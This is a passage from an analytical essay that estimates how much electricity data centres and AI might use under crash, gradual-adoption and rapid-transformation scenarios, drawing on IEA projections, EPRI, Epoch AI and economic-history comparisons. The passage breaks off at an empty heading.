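Chip sales have grown even faster. Nvidia, the leading maker of accelerators, had revenue of $81.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2026, of which $75.2 billion came from data centres. In November it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

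Those sales show that the boom continues, but they are weak evidence that it will be profitable. Most of Nvidia's revenue is the same money that cloud companies report as capital spending. Wang and Chen add that customers may order twice as much as they need during a shortage, and that some suppliers invest in their own customers and get the money back as sales. Cloud revenue is better evidence, though part of it comes from AI developers who are spending their investors' money.

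How much the final users pay matters most. The IEA reports that over the year to early 2026, the major AI developers' revenue grew fivefold and their active users threefold. Revenue per user therefore rose by about two-thirds, which is evidence against the idea that people only want AI when it is free. But growth rates don't show whether revenue covers costs, and if revenue started small, it may still be well short of $215 billion after growing fivefold.

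Doubts about AI's usefulness have held up less well than doubts about its finances. In 2025, Lovins described many AI services as solutions in search of a problem. That view is harder to defend now that leading models can complete long software tasks. If AI proves to be a bubble, the technology will probably still work.

A fall in share prices would not necessarily stop construction. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to need far less computing than its American rivals, and Nvidia lost $589 billion of market value in one day. But data-centre spending went on to set new records.

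### Why overbuilt railways and fibre were still useful

Investors in a financial bubble pay too much, or too early, but people may still use what they funded. Wang and Chen give the example of railways, whose companies overbuilt and borrowed heavily. The lines were valuable to society even where investors lost money.

Optical fibre is a closer match. For a few months in 1995 and 1996, internet use grew at a rate that doubled it in about 100 days, and telecoms companies planned as though that growth would continue. Lovins recounts that they expanded their fibre networks tenfold between 1996 and 2000, much of it with borrowed money. In 2002, 97% of the fibre was still unused. The fibre took about a decade to start making money, and many of the original investors had lost their investment by then.

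AI's demand for electricity could recover in the same way, but most of the equipment would not stay useful long enough to serve it. Fibre buried in 1999 could still carry traffic ten years later, while a server from 2026 will face competition from much more efficient models within a few years. Buildings, grid connections, power lines and power plants last for decades, but they account for a smaller share of the spending. Energy equipment makes up only about $780 billion, or 20%, of the $3.9 trillion in the IEA's central projection, and computers make up much of the rest.

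However, the grid connections that would outlast a crash are also the part in shortest supply. New ones take five to ten years in many places. After a crash, a company could buy an empty building that already has a connection, fill it with new servers and start using electricity much sooner than it could on a new site. Demand might therefore recover faster than it did for fibre or for the gas plants of 2000. This is an inference, and it would not hold if the crash happened because customers no longer wanted much AI, rather than because builders had borrowed too much.

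### Electricity use after a crash

The IEA's Headwinds Case is the closest published scenario to a crash. It assumes slower adoption, weaker investment, and construction delays caused by local opposition and electricity shortages. The table compares it with the Base Case, using the IEA's 2026 figures in TWh.

| Type of data centre | 2025 | 2030, Base | 2030, Headwinds | 2035, Headwinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
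| Hyperscale | 200 | 378 | 275 | 292 |
| Colocation and service provider | 170 | 355 | 303 | 378 |
| Enterprise | 115 | 213 | 255 | 272 |
| All | 485 | 945 | 833 | 942 |

Electricity use in Headwinds grows by about 11% a year until 2030 and about 2.5% a year after that, because companies continue to add servers, though more slowly than in the Base Case. The capacity of their computing equipment rises from 82 GW in 2025 to 148 GW in 2030, compared with 174 GW in the Base Case. Businesses' own data centres use more electricity than in the Base Case, probably because fewer businesses move their computing to the cloud. Those sites are less efficient than cloud data centres, which cancels out part of the saving from slower growth in AI.

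In the first version of Headwinds, published in 2025, consumption levelled off at around 700 TWh after 2030, as more efficient equipment offset heavier use. The 2026 version's figure for 2035 is about a third higher, although the IEA describes the case as largely unchanged. The IEA says Headwinds now diverges from the Base Case somewhat later, because investment has so much momentum and people are adopting AI agents, which use far more electricity than simple chatbots. A later crash would therefore start from a higher level of consumption.

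A rough calculation suggests that data centres could still use more electricity after a harder crash than they did in 2025. If electricity use follows the Base Case until 2027, growing at a steady rate, AI-focused data centres would then use about 236 TWh a year and all others about 387 TWh. If investment stopped and the AI servers had half as much work, their electricity use would fall by 38%, assuming the same idle draw as in the earlier example. The total would drop from 623 to about 533 TWh, 10% more than in 2025. At the present carbon intensity of about 360 g/kWh, the 90 TWh reduction would avoid some 32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If owners switched off half of the AI servers instead, the total would be about 505 TWh. It would return to the 2025 level only if AI-focused sites cut their use by 58% and use at all other data centres stopped growing.

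Owners also have a good reason to keep servers running. A one-gigawatt site costs $40 billion to $50 billion to build, but the electricity to run it at full power for a year would cost less than $0.9 billion at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Once someone has paid for the servers, it makes sense to run them as long as customers pay enough to cover electricity, staff and maintenance. A company that bought the site cheaply from a bankrupt owner could charge much less than the original owner had planned, and low prices would increase use. Investment could therefore collapse while electricity use fell only a little.

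China has had something like a local version of this. Senior officials, including the president, have warned against investing too much in data centres, and the IEA reports that companies cancelled a large number of projects around the end of 2025. Lovins cites a *Technology Review* article that relays local reports of up to 80% of China's newly built computing capacity standing unused. That figure is less well documented than the cancellations and may describe only the worst cases. Despite overbuilding in some places, the country's data centres used 117 TWh in 2025, up from 102 TWh in 2024. Without knowing the capacity of the cancelled projects, it is hard to say how much growth the cancellations prevented.

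### Emissions from hardware that nobody uses

A crash cannot undo the emissions from making chips and servers, and estimates of those emissions vary widely. Lovins suggests that making the AI processors installed in 2023 took perhaps an eighth as much energy as they use. If he means a year's use, and energy is equally carbon-intensive in the factory and the data centre, manufacturing causes about 2% of the lifetime emissions of a server that runs for five years. If the owner scraps the server after one year, the share rises to 11%.

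The 30% share that Rottenberg and colleagues cite for all information technology gives a much higher result. If it applied to a server with a five-year life, scrapping the server after one year would raise it to 68%. The 30% is probably too high for busy AI servers, but the starting estimates differ so much that any precise result deserves little trust.

Selling unwanted servers to someone who will use them would avoid some of this waste. It would also keep older, less efficient equipment running for longer, and on a grid that burns a lot of coal, that could emit more carbon than reuse saves.

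### Power plants and lines without customers

Power plants are a larger risk because they last so long. AI could leave a surplus of them, like the well-documented surplus of American gas plants after 2000, but this is still a prediction. The IEA says only that a pullback could "in theory" leave energy companies with stranded assets, meaning plants or lines that can no longer earn back their cost.

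Some of the building has already happened, though. Lovins counted about 11 GW of fossil-fuelled plants built to power data centres by May 2025, and about 9 GW more that owners had kept open, or might keep open, instead of retiring. Regulators had recently approved about $3 billion of new fossil-fuelled plants in Georgia and about $3 billion more in Louisiana.

Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, but most of the large makers are expanding output within their existing factories instead of building new ones, apparently because they remember the last surplus. According to the IEA, data centres were not the main reason for the increase in orders worldwide, so other buyers could take some of the turbines if demand from data centres fell. Power plants built on a data centre's own site would be the most exposed, because they might have no other customer.

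A gas plant that stands idle emits almost nothing. Emissions fall if its owner runs it in place of an old coal plant, but rise if a utility runs it to recover its cost and puts off building wind or solar. Nobody can say in advance which would happen more often.

### Who pays for the surplus

Many American utilities can recover the cost of approved power plants and lines from all their customers. If a utility spent $3 billion on power plants for data centres that never opened, and recovered the money over 30 years at a return of 8%, it would need about $266 million a year. That is roughly $9 a month from each of 2.5 million customers, unless the utility could sell the electricity elsewhere.

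Even without a crash, data centres have shifted some costs to other people. Lovins cites a Harvard Law School study that found utilities commonly try to pass part of data centres' costs on to existing customers. Colorado's largest utility gives data centres a discount of 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, and its other customers make up the difference. In Virginia, a state study estimated that household bills could rise by $14 to $37 a month by 2040. That estimate assumes that the data centres arrive, so it does not measure the cost of a bubble. The effect of a crash on bills is inferred from how utilities set their rates.

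Regulators or utilities in 24 US states have approved or proposed rules that make data centres carry more of the risk, the IEA reports. Some rules require a deposit in case the developer never builds. Others set minimum payments for up to 20 years, or charge a fee for closing early. But a long contract is worth little if the customer goes bankrupt, and a crash would cause bankruptcies. Lovins would therefore require developers to back their promises with bonds or insurance, so that someone outside the utility has to price the risk of default.

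### What would happen to clean-power contracts

Technology companies signed around 40% of the world's corporate power purchase agreements for renewable energy in 2025. A power purchase agreement, or PPA, is a long-term contract to buy a power plant's output at an agreed price. According to the IEA, data-centre companies' renewable PPAs now cover electricity equal to almost half of what the sector uses.

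The contracts are documented, but what a crash would do to them can only be inferred. Existing wind and solar farms would keep generating, because they have no fuel to pay for. Other customers could use their electricity in place of power from coal and gas, which Lovins counts as a benefit of weaker AI demand.

Projects still being planned would fare worse. Developers often need a long contract with a rich customer before a bank will lend to them, and a technology company in trouble would sign fewer of these. New nuclear designs look especially vulnerable. By the end of 2025, data-centre companies had agreements covering 45 GW of small modular reactors, which manufacturers hope to build largely in factories. The first are not due until around 2030. Lovins argues that at least 10 GW of the deals announced by May 2025 were expressions of interest that the buyers could abandon without breaking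 a contract.

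## The case that AI is a lasting but ordinary technology, and its footprint

Railways and optical fibre eventually gained customers, after many of the first investors had lost money. AI might do the same without a crash. In that case, people would keep paying for it, firms would slowly work out how to use it, and electricity use would rise for decades.

### Why adoption might take decades

The best-known argument for this future is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. They expect AI to change the economy a great deal, but over decades and with people still in control of it.

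Narayanan and Kapoor's argument distinguishes improving a model from changing how people work. After researchers improve a model, someone has to build a product around it, and organisations then have to change their procedures and staffing to benefit much from it. Faster research does little to shorten those later steps, which take even longer where mistakes are dangerous. They give the example of a sepsis-prediction tool made by the health-software company Epic. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

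They also distinguish how many people use AI from how much they use it. They cite a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, which found that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, a faster uptake than personal computers had in their early years. But most people used it so rarely that it helped with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

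The usual precedent is the history of electricity, which the economic historian Paul David told in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, yet in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half. Early adopters had mostly replaced one big steam engine with one big motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because engineers could then lay out a factory in the order of the work. That often required a new building, so owners waited for the old one to wear out.

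Computers took about as long. The economist Robert Solow complained in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, more than 40 years after the first commercial computers.

But electricity demand can rise before productivity does. A factory with one big motor used plenty of power before its owner saw much benefit, and a firm that is still experimenting with AI also keeps servers busy. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore better evidence about economic growth than about electricity use.

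### How the argument looks in late 2026

Models have improved very quickly since the essay appeared. According to the Government Office for Science, the length of software task that leading models can manage has doubled about every three months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a model completes tasks of that length only half the time. At that success rate, a firm can't hand over a job without someone to check the result. But the same progress makes models more reliable on shorter tasks, and a firm has to reorganise less to use an assistant that can do several hours of work and test it. At least one of their speed limits is therefore probably weaker than it was in 2025.

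Figures on AI use support both sides. AI developers' revenue grew fivefold in the year to early 2026, which would be unlikely if people were trying chatbots once and losing interest. Change looks slower in established industries. In an IEA survey of energy companies, the largest barrier to using more AI was a lack of digital skills, and fragmented data and security concerns also held companies back. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* also describes the energy sector's struggle to use AI tools, and contrasts it with the money going into data centres. But energy is only one industry, and a cautious one. Software firms face far fewer obstacles because they can test a program in minutes and rarely need a regulator's approval.

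The type of use matters more for electricity than the number of users. The IEA calculates that replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. Generating video, or having an AI agent carry out a long task, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer. AI's footprint could therefore be small even if everybody chatted with it. The large footprints come from firms handing whole jobs to AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to happen slowly.

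### The Base Case to 2035

Narayanan and Kapoor don't forecast electricity use. The closest estimate of AI's footprint in the future they describe is the IEA's Base Case, which starts from expected server shipments. In the April 2026 version, electricity use rises from 485 TWh in 2025 to about 950 TWh in 2030 for data centres, and from roughly 150 TWh to 465 TWh for AI-focused sites.

To match that projection, growth in electricity use at AI-focused sites would have to slow from 50% in 2025 to an average of about 25% a year. Use at all other data centres would rise by about 43% over the five years, from 335 to 480 TWh, and account for nearly a third of the total increase. After 2030, the whole sector's use would grow by only about 5% a year, reaching 1,193 TWh in 2035.

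Even so, the Base Case assumes fast growth for an ordinary technology. A tripling in five years fits awkwardly with adoption over several decades, unless companies build well ahead of their customers or early uses need a lot of computing. Someone who fully accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's argument might expect a lower figure for 2030 and steadier growth after that.

In a newer projection, published in November 2026 in its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, the IEA expects data centres to use roughly 1,000 TWh in 2030 under its Stated Policies Scenario (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). That scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force (Evans, *IEA*, Carbon Brief, 2026). Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, gives the projected increase in emissions. The table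 combines the two sets of figures, applying the 70% increase to the estimate of 175 million tonnes for 2025.

| | 2025 | 2030, April outlook | 2030, November outlook | 2035, April outlook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity (TWh) | 485 | 945 | about 1,000 | 1,193 |
| Carbon dioxide (million tonnes) | about 175 | – | about 300 | about 350 |
| Carbon intensity (g/kWh) | about 360 | – | about 300 | about 290 |

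The new figure for 2030, about 1,000 TWh, is 5% or 6% above the old one, though some of the difference may be rounding. It is close to the 1,008 TWh of the Lift-Off Case, which was the IEA's highest projection in April. If the rise is real, the central expectation has moved to the top of the earlier range within seven months. But Evans reports that the outlook's main scenarios changed little from the year before, so one round number is weak evidence of such a shift. The new figure is still the better one to use because it is more recent.

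In the November figures, electricity use doubles by 2030 while emissions rise by 70%, which implies that average emissions per kilowatt-hour fall by about a sixth. That average covers power supplies ranging from mostly gas in the United States to mostly renewables in the European Union, according to Kitson.

The April figure for 2035, about 350 million tonnes, would be about 2% of the power sector's emissions. The IEA (2025) had said in slides that the 2035 level could be 500 million tonnes, or 1.5% of all emissions from energy. The April figure would be about 1% of the same energy total.

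Data centres would also remain a small part of world electricity demand. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports an IEA forecast that world consumption will rise from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030. Under the November projection, data centres would use 3% of the 2030 total and cause just under 10% of the growth. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* lists industry, electric vehicles, appliances and air conditioning among the other drivers.

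### Why a small world share can be a large local one

The United States accounted for 46% of data centres' electricity use in 2025, and China and Europe for most of the rest. Fan, Wilson and colleagues point out in *Data centre energy demand projections within shared socioeconomic pathways* that demand from data centres is far more geographically concentrated than demand from electric vehicles.

The United States uses a little over 4,000 TWh of electricity a year, and data centres used more than 5% of that in 2025. The IEA expects the country to have about 100 GW of data centres in 2030. At 49% utilisation, they would use roughly 430 TWh a year, or about a tenth of what the country uses today. The share varies even more between states. The Electric Power Research Institute estimated that data centres used about a quarter of Virginia's electricity in 2023.

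Data centres can use a large share of a small country's electricity while accounting for little of the world total. In Ireland, they used 22% of metered electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015, according to the Central Statistics Office. That was about 7 TWh, less than 2% of what data centres used worldwide. A new 1 GW site running at 80% of capacity would use another 7 TWh, raising Ireland's electricity use by over a fifth.

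Malaysia is at an earlier stage. PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030* lists Malaysia and Singapore as places where demand is emerging, and Eco-Business describes Southeast Asia as a critical hub for AI infrastructure. The share in such a country could climb quickly in a decade when the world share rises from under 2% to 3%. The global figure is the right one for judging AI's effect on the climate, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular grid can cope.

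### Data centres in climate scenarios to 2050

Most forecasts stop at 2030 or 2035, but climate researchers need figures for the middle of the century. They usually work with the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, five standard storylines about how population, income and politics might develop. Fan and colleagues worked out how much electricity data centres would use in each.

They had too little information to model servers and chips in 2050, so they looked at how data centres' electricity use had responded to digitalisation in the past. They describe their method as drawing on three historical periods since 2010, although one of the three lies mostly in the future:

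- From 2010 to 2017, people used far more computing, but efficiency improved about as fast and electricity use stayed roughly flat.
- From 2020 to 2024, use grew faster than efficiency, and consumption rose.
- From 2025 to 2030, Fan and colleagues take over the IEA's 2025 projections of an AI boom.

They left out 2019, 2021 and 2022, which they call "fog years", because the data for those years are missing or inconsistent.

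For the two past periods they measured an elasticity, the percentage change in data centres' electricity use that went with a 1% rise in digitalisation. Their measure of digitalisation is a United Nations index of online public services, telecoms networks and education. The relationship is:

*change in ln(electricity use) = β × change in ln(digitalisation) + regional term*

Here ln is the natural logarithm, β is the elasticity, and the regional term covers local conditions such as electricity prices. β averaged about −0.5 in the efficient years and was as high as 7.5 in the later years. If a region's index rose by 5% and its regional term stayed the same, its data centres would use about 2% less electricity with a β of −0.5 and about 44% more with a β of 7.5.

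This gap is the main reason the results vary so widely. From 2030 onwards, each storyline has a lower path, in which the trend of the efficient years returns, and an upper path, in which the trend of recent years continues. The storylines also differ from one another because richer and more cooperative worlds digitalise faster. "Fossil-fuelled Development", with rapid economic growth, has the highest electricity use, and "Regional Rivalry", a fragmented world of resurgent nationalism, has the lowest.

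Fan and colleagues give an overall result of 1,800 to 5,000 TWh in 2050, but the full uncertainty is wider. In "Middle of the Road", the storyline that mostly continues past trends, the central estimate is 2,500 TWh, with a range of 770 to 4,300 TWh. The central estimate would be about 5% of the world's electricity in 2050 and implies growth of 4.9% a year after 2030, almost the same as the rate in the IEA's Base Case between 2030 and 2035.

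In North America and Europe, uncertainty about data centres themselves matters more than which storyline comes true. The opposite is true in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, where the industry is young and depends more on general economic growth.

The evidence behind the two elasticities is thin. Each comes from a handful of world regions over about five years, and Fan and colleagues present the method as a rule of thumb for building scenarios. The lower path also depends on 2025 figures with a low case of 700 TWh for 2035, which the IEA has since replaced with 942 TWh. Consumption could still flatten again, but from a higher level.

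One of Fan and colleagues' comparisons reveals a gap in climate research. Integrated assessment models, which link the economy, the energy system and emissions, usually count data centres as part of commercial buildings and assume that category grows with population and income. One such model projects that all of North America's commercial buildings will use 987 TWh in 2050, while Fan and colleagues expect the region's data centres alone to use around 1,200 TWh. The two figures can't both be right, and a climate scenario that relies on the first may not account for AI's electricity use.

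They allot data centres 1% of the carbon dioxide that the world could emit from 2020 onwards within a given temperature limit. To stay within that share, data centres' electricity would have to average about 300 g of carbon dioxide per kWh or less from 2030 for 2°C of warming, and roughly 70 to 100 g/kWh for 1.5°C. In "Middle of the Road", the figure is still 338 g/kWh in 2050, which would mean emissions of about 845 million tonnes a year if data centres used 2,500 TWh.

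That looks too pessimistic, since the IEA's April figures imply about 290 g/kWh as early as 2035. At 100 g/kWh, generating the same electricity would emit 250 million tonnes, less than the IEA expects in 2035. The 1% share is also a choice. It roughly matches the present share of data centres and networks in energy emissions, so a fast-growing sector would have to clean up faster than others. Allowing growing sectors a larger share would make the target easier to meet.

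### Objections to the middle path

People who expect AI to crash and people who expect it to take off can both object that a central estimate is only a midpoint between their forecasts. The objection has some force against the projections for 2050. Fan and colleagues tied their central path to the IEA's old Base Case of 1,200 TWh for 2035, which was halfway between the low case of 700 TWh and the high case of 1,700 TWh. Their central figure for 2050, 2,500 TWh, is also almost exactly halfway between the low and high figures of 770 and 4,300 TWh. It would be wrong if AI either collapsed or took off.

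The complaint fits the IEA less well. Its modellers built the Base Case from expected shipments, and the current figure for 2035, 1,193 TWh, is nearly 100 TWh below the midpoint of Headwinds and Lift-Off. But the Base Case can still mislead planners. If they built for that figure, they would have 251 TWh too much in Headwinds and 444 TWh too little in Lift-Off.

Some modellers include scenarios in which demand falls. Fan and colleagues describe four by Wijnhoven and Paccou, in which AI alone uses 510 to 880 TWh of electricity in 2030 and 190 to 1,370 TWh in 2035. In at least one of them, AI's electricity use drops by more than 60% in five years. Two of the scenarios are called "energy crunch" and "limits to growth", names that suggest a shortage of power more than a loss of investors.

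Fan and colleagues warn that long-term projections made during a rapid expansion may be caught in a "hype cycle". They mention reports of underused data centres and doubt that valuable uses beyond developing language models have fully arrived. Their own central path carries the same risk, because it starts from the IEA's figure for 2030.

Critics on the other side say the IEA tends to miss turning points. Its work on energy as a whole offers some evidence for this. According to the Carbon Brief headlines that Evans links to, the 2018 outlook suggested that global coal use might already have peaked, and the 2023 outlook suggested that carbon dioxide emissions could peak as soon as that year. Coal use has since set new records, and the 2026 outlook puts the possible peak in emissions at 2025. The IEA has also raised its figures for electricity. Latitude Media's *AI is not a primary driver of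 electricity demand* reports that the 2024 outlook put demand 2,200 TWh, or 6%, higher than the 2023 outlook did. That increase is more than twice the electricity that data centres are likely to use in 2030.

None of this proves much about data centres. The IEA published its first detailed projections for AI only in April 2025, so it has hardly had time to miss a change in trend. The last such change came around 2017, when data centres' electricity use began to rise sharply after years of little change. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have missed it.

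Electricity demand from data centres could exceed the IEA's Base Case after 2030, when growth in that scenario slows from about 14% a year to 5%. The IEA sees this as possible if manufacturers clear the current shortages and people adopt the more energy-intensive uses of AI. If growth continued at 14%, data centres would use about 1,840 TWh in 2035, some 200 TWh more than in the Lift-Off Case.

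## The case that AI transforms the economy, and the electricity that would take

Growth of 14% a year looks slow to people who expect AI to do most human work or to speed up research many times over. They think computing power would then be so profitable that its owners could pay almost any price for electricity.

### Why data centres could outbid other users

The argument starts from what a chip costs and what it might earn. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and the research group Epoch AI, puts the price of a leading AI chip at $30,000 to $40,000 and its power draw at close to 2 kilowatts. Chips account for about half of spending on AI data centres, so each one requires around $70,000 of total investment. If the chip lasts five years and investors want a 10% annual return, that investment costs about $21,000 a year. Electricity at 10 cents per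 kilowatt-hour adds only $1,750.

If one accelerator could do a job that now pays $50,000 a year, its owner could pay up to $1.66 per kilowatt-hour for electricity, more than 16 times as much, before losing money. An aluminium smelter would have to close long before the price reached that level. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) similarly argues that energy is cheap compared with hardware in today's market, so companies that can afford the chips can probably afford the power.

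As a rough estimate on the same assumptions, a billion accelerators each doing one such job would draw 2,000 GW and use about 17,500 TWh a year, or 62% of the electricity the world used in 2025. If each accelerator did the work of ten people, the total would be 1,750 TWh. Nobody knows which ratio is closer, and it would affect electricity use in this future more than almost anything else.

The high price would last only while AI labour was scarce. As more accelerators did the same work, competition would push the price of that work down towards its cost, and the accelerators' owners could no longer pay $1.66. Demand for electricity would keep growing only if people wanted much more of the work at the lower price.

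There is some evidence that AI computing already brings in more revenue for the electricity it uses. In about a year, the major AI developers' revenue grew fivefold while electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew by 50%, so revenue per kilowatt-hour roughly tripled. But the two figures cover slightly different periods, and fast growth is easier from a low base.

### How growth could feed on itself

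High earnings alone would cause a boom. People who expect a transformation also think AI will help make more AI, first through research and then through industry.

AI research consists largely of writing software and running experiments. Leading models can already complete some 12-hour software tasks, which is long enough to write and test the code for many experiments, but this is little evidence that they can choose which experiments are worth running. Research also uses a lot of computing power. Ostrovsky reports that at three developers, including OpenAI, final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of spending on computing for research and development. If AI did more of the research, developers would need computers to run the AI researchers as well as their experiments.

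Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a computer model of how this might affect the economy. Companies invest in computing power, which lets AI automate more tasks. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more computing power. The model slows this cycle with adjustment costs, which make rapid expansion expensive, and with the assumption that new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. Users can choose their own values for the main assumptions, so the results show what follows from those assumptions and are not a forecast.

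*The industrial explosion*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, extends the argument to factories. Once robots can make robots, industry can grow without more human workers. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought's Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill describe three phases. AI first directs human workers, then automated factories copy themselves, and finally manufacturers build things atom by atom. They discuss the case for an economy that eventually doubles every week.

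The essay's estimate is that the number of robots will double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. Suppose the first doubling takes a year, and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. Their number would become infinite after six years, so some physical limit has to stop the process first.

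Economic growth has sped up before. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, the economist Robin Hanson divides human history into three periods of roughly steady growth. The economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every thousand years under farming and every 15 years under industry. If the next shift were as large as one of the last two, the doubling time would fall to between three weeks and three months, though two shifts are very little evidence for a third.

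### The IEA's highest scenario

The IEA's Lift-Off Case assumes that people adopt AI faster than in the Base Case, and that manufacturers and governments gradually clear the shortages of chips, equipment and grid connections. In this scenario, data centres use 1,008 TWh of electricity in 2030 and 1,637 TWh in 2035, and their installed capacity rises from 114 GW in 2025 to 383 GW in 2035.

In the 2025 version, electricity use tripled between 2024 and 2030, to about 1,250 TWh. The new figure is about a fifth lower, because the IEA now thinks bottlenecks will keep fast growth closer to the Base Case until 2030.

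The Lift-Off case is still far from a transformative future. In it, electricity use grows by about 16% a year until 2030 and 10% a year after that, both slower than the 17% growth in 2025. An economy in which AI was taking over most work would presumably need more computing power each year than a chatbot boom did. The IEA acknowledges that demand after 2030 could exceed even the Lift-Off case.

### How much power the largest training runs might need

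Epoch AI and EPRI start from trends in AI development instead of server sales. Their forecast for the largest training runs uses a simple relationship:

*growth in power = growth in computing ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in duration)*

The computing power used to train the largest models has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. EPRI assumes that hardware efficiency will improve by 33% to 52% a year and that training runs will get 10% to 20% longer each year. With values in the middle of those ranges, power demand grows by 4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15), or about 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, the power needed for a training run would rise from 100 megawatts in early 2025 to about 12 gigawatts five years later. EPRI's full range for 2030 is 4 to 16 gigawatts.

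The forecast is higher than the past trend of 2.2-fold a year because training runs can't keep getting longer. Most already take around 100 days. A developer who trained a model for more than 14 or 15 months would lose to a rival who started later, with better chips and algorithms, and finished at the same time. To use more computing power in the same time, developers need to run more chips at once. If they slow down instead, the forecast is too high.

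Newer evidence fits at least the lower part of the range. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the IEA counts 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 GW, an average of about 540 MW. The site that trained xAI's Grok 3 in early 2025 drew about 150 MW.

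In July 2026, Ostrovsky gave a figure of 10 GW for a single training run by the end of the decade. Running at full power for 200 days, it would use 48 TWh, two-thirds of what all of Europe's data centres used in 2025. The largest American power plant has a capacity of about 7 GW, so developers would probably have to spread the run over several sites. Epoch AI has sketched a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Google has already trained models across more than one metropolitan area, though on a much smaller scale.

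### Projections for the United States

A single training run accounts for only part of the power AI needs, because several companies train models at the same time and their customers use the finished ones. In 2025, EPRI and Epoch AI used four methods to estimate the power capacity of all AI data centres in 2030, assuming that half of it would be in the United States.

| What continues until 2030 | Growth per year | World (GW) | US (GW) |
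|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, as forecast by Bloomberg Intelligence | 5% | 60 | 30 |
| Spending, at its 2025 growth rate | 40% | 100 | 50 |
| Power needed by installed AI chips | 64% | 120 | 60 |
| Chip production, expanding aggressively | 70% | 140 | 70 |

All four estimates start from about 10 GW worldwide in 2025, which was probably too low. Epoch AI later put the world total at about 30 GW in the last quarter of that year. According to Ostrovsky's update, US AI data centres alone could need 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues.

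That is well above the IEA's central projection. If the sites drew 60% of their capacity on average (roughly what 30 GW and 150 TWh imply for 2025), 100 GW would use about 525 TWh a year in the United States alone, compared with the IEA's 465 TWh for AI-focused data centres worldwide. Their average draw would be 60 GW, about half the 120 GW that American industry averaged in 2025. Ostrovsky instead compares industry's average with the data centres' full 100 GW capacity.

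The difference comes mainly from what each forecaster thinks can be built. Epoch AI does not model limits on power supply in detail and warns that growth at the top of its range may not be feasible by 2030. EPRI's own forecast for all US data centres, *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), is based on a count of projects. Data centres would use 9% of US electricity in 2030 if most of those under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning open. The share rises to 13% if all of those under construction, three-quarters of those in advanced planning and a tenth of those at an early stage open. The highest estimate is 17%, or about 700 TWh at today's total US consumption, which is enough to include Ostrovsky's 525 TWh.

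### Growth of 50% a year until 2040

None of these forecasts goes far beyond 2030. A simple extrapolation illustrates what could follow if AI began to transform the economy then. It starts from the IEA's 465 TWh for AI-focused data centres in 2030 and applies their 2025 growth rate of 50% a year.

| Year | AI-focused data centres (TWh) | Increase on the year before (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 465 | – |
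| 2032 | 1,046 | 349 |
| 2034 | 2,354 | 785 |
| 2035 | 3,531 | 1,177 |
| 2036 | 5,297 | 1,766 |
| 2038 | 11,917 | 3,972 |
| 2040 | 26,814 | 8,938 |

AI would use about 26,800 TWh of electricity in 2040, close to the 28,200 TWh that the whole world used in 2025. Its average demand would be about 3,060 GW, the output of some 3,000 large nuclear reactors. The experts' highest estimate for AI in 2040 is 8,311 TWh, which requires growth of 33% a year from the same starting point.

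AI's added demand doesn't look impossible to meet in the early years. IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that renewable output will rise by about 1,000 TWh a year this decade, with over 600 TWh of that from solar panels. AI would add 349 TWh of demand in 2032, about a third of that yearly rise in renewable output. By 2035, it would add more than the entire rise. For solar power alone to meet AI's added demand in 2040, its output would have to grow that year by 15 times the forecast annual amount. To reach that pace, solar construction would need to expand by 31% a year throughout the 2030s, which the industry has managed before, but from a far smaller base.

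Money would probably run out before space for solar panels. At $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, the data centres that opened in 2035 would cost between $5 trillion and $7 trillion if every site ran at full power. Those that opened in 2040 would cost $41 trillion to $51 trillion, over a third of the world economy's current annual output. Better chips might not reduce the cost much. EPRI expects the cost per gigawatt to stay about the same, because chips' price per calculation is falling almost as fast as their energy use per calculation.

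The extrapolation holds only if AI has already made the world much richer by the late 2030s. If the economy kept growing at its usual few per cent a year, investors could not pay for the data centres, and growth in data centres would have to slow within a few years of 2035. Shortages of chips and grid connections, or local opposition, could slow it much sooner.

### What sets the ultimate limit

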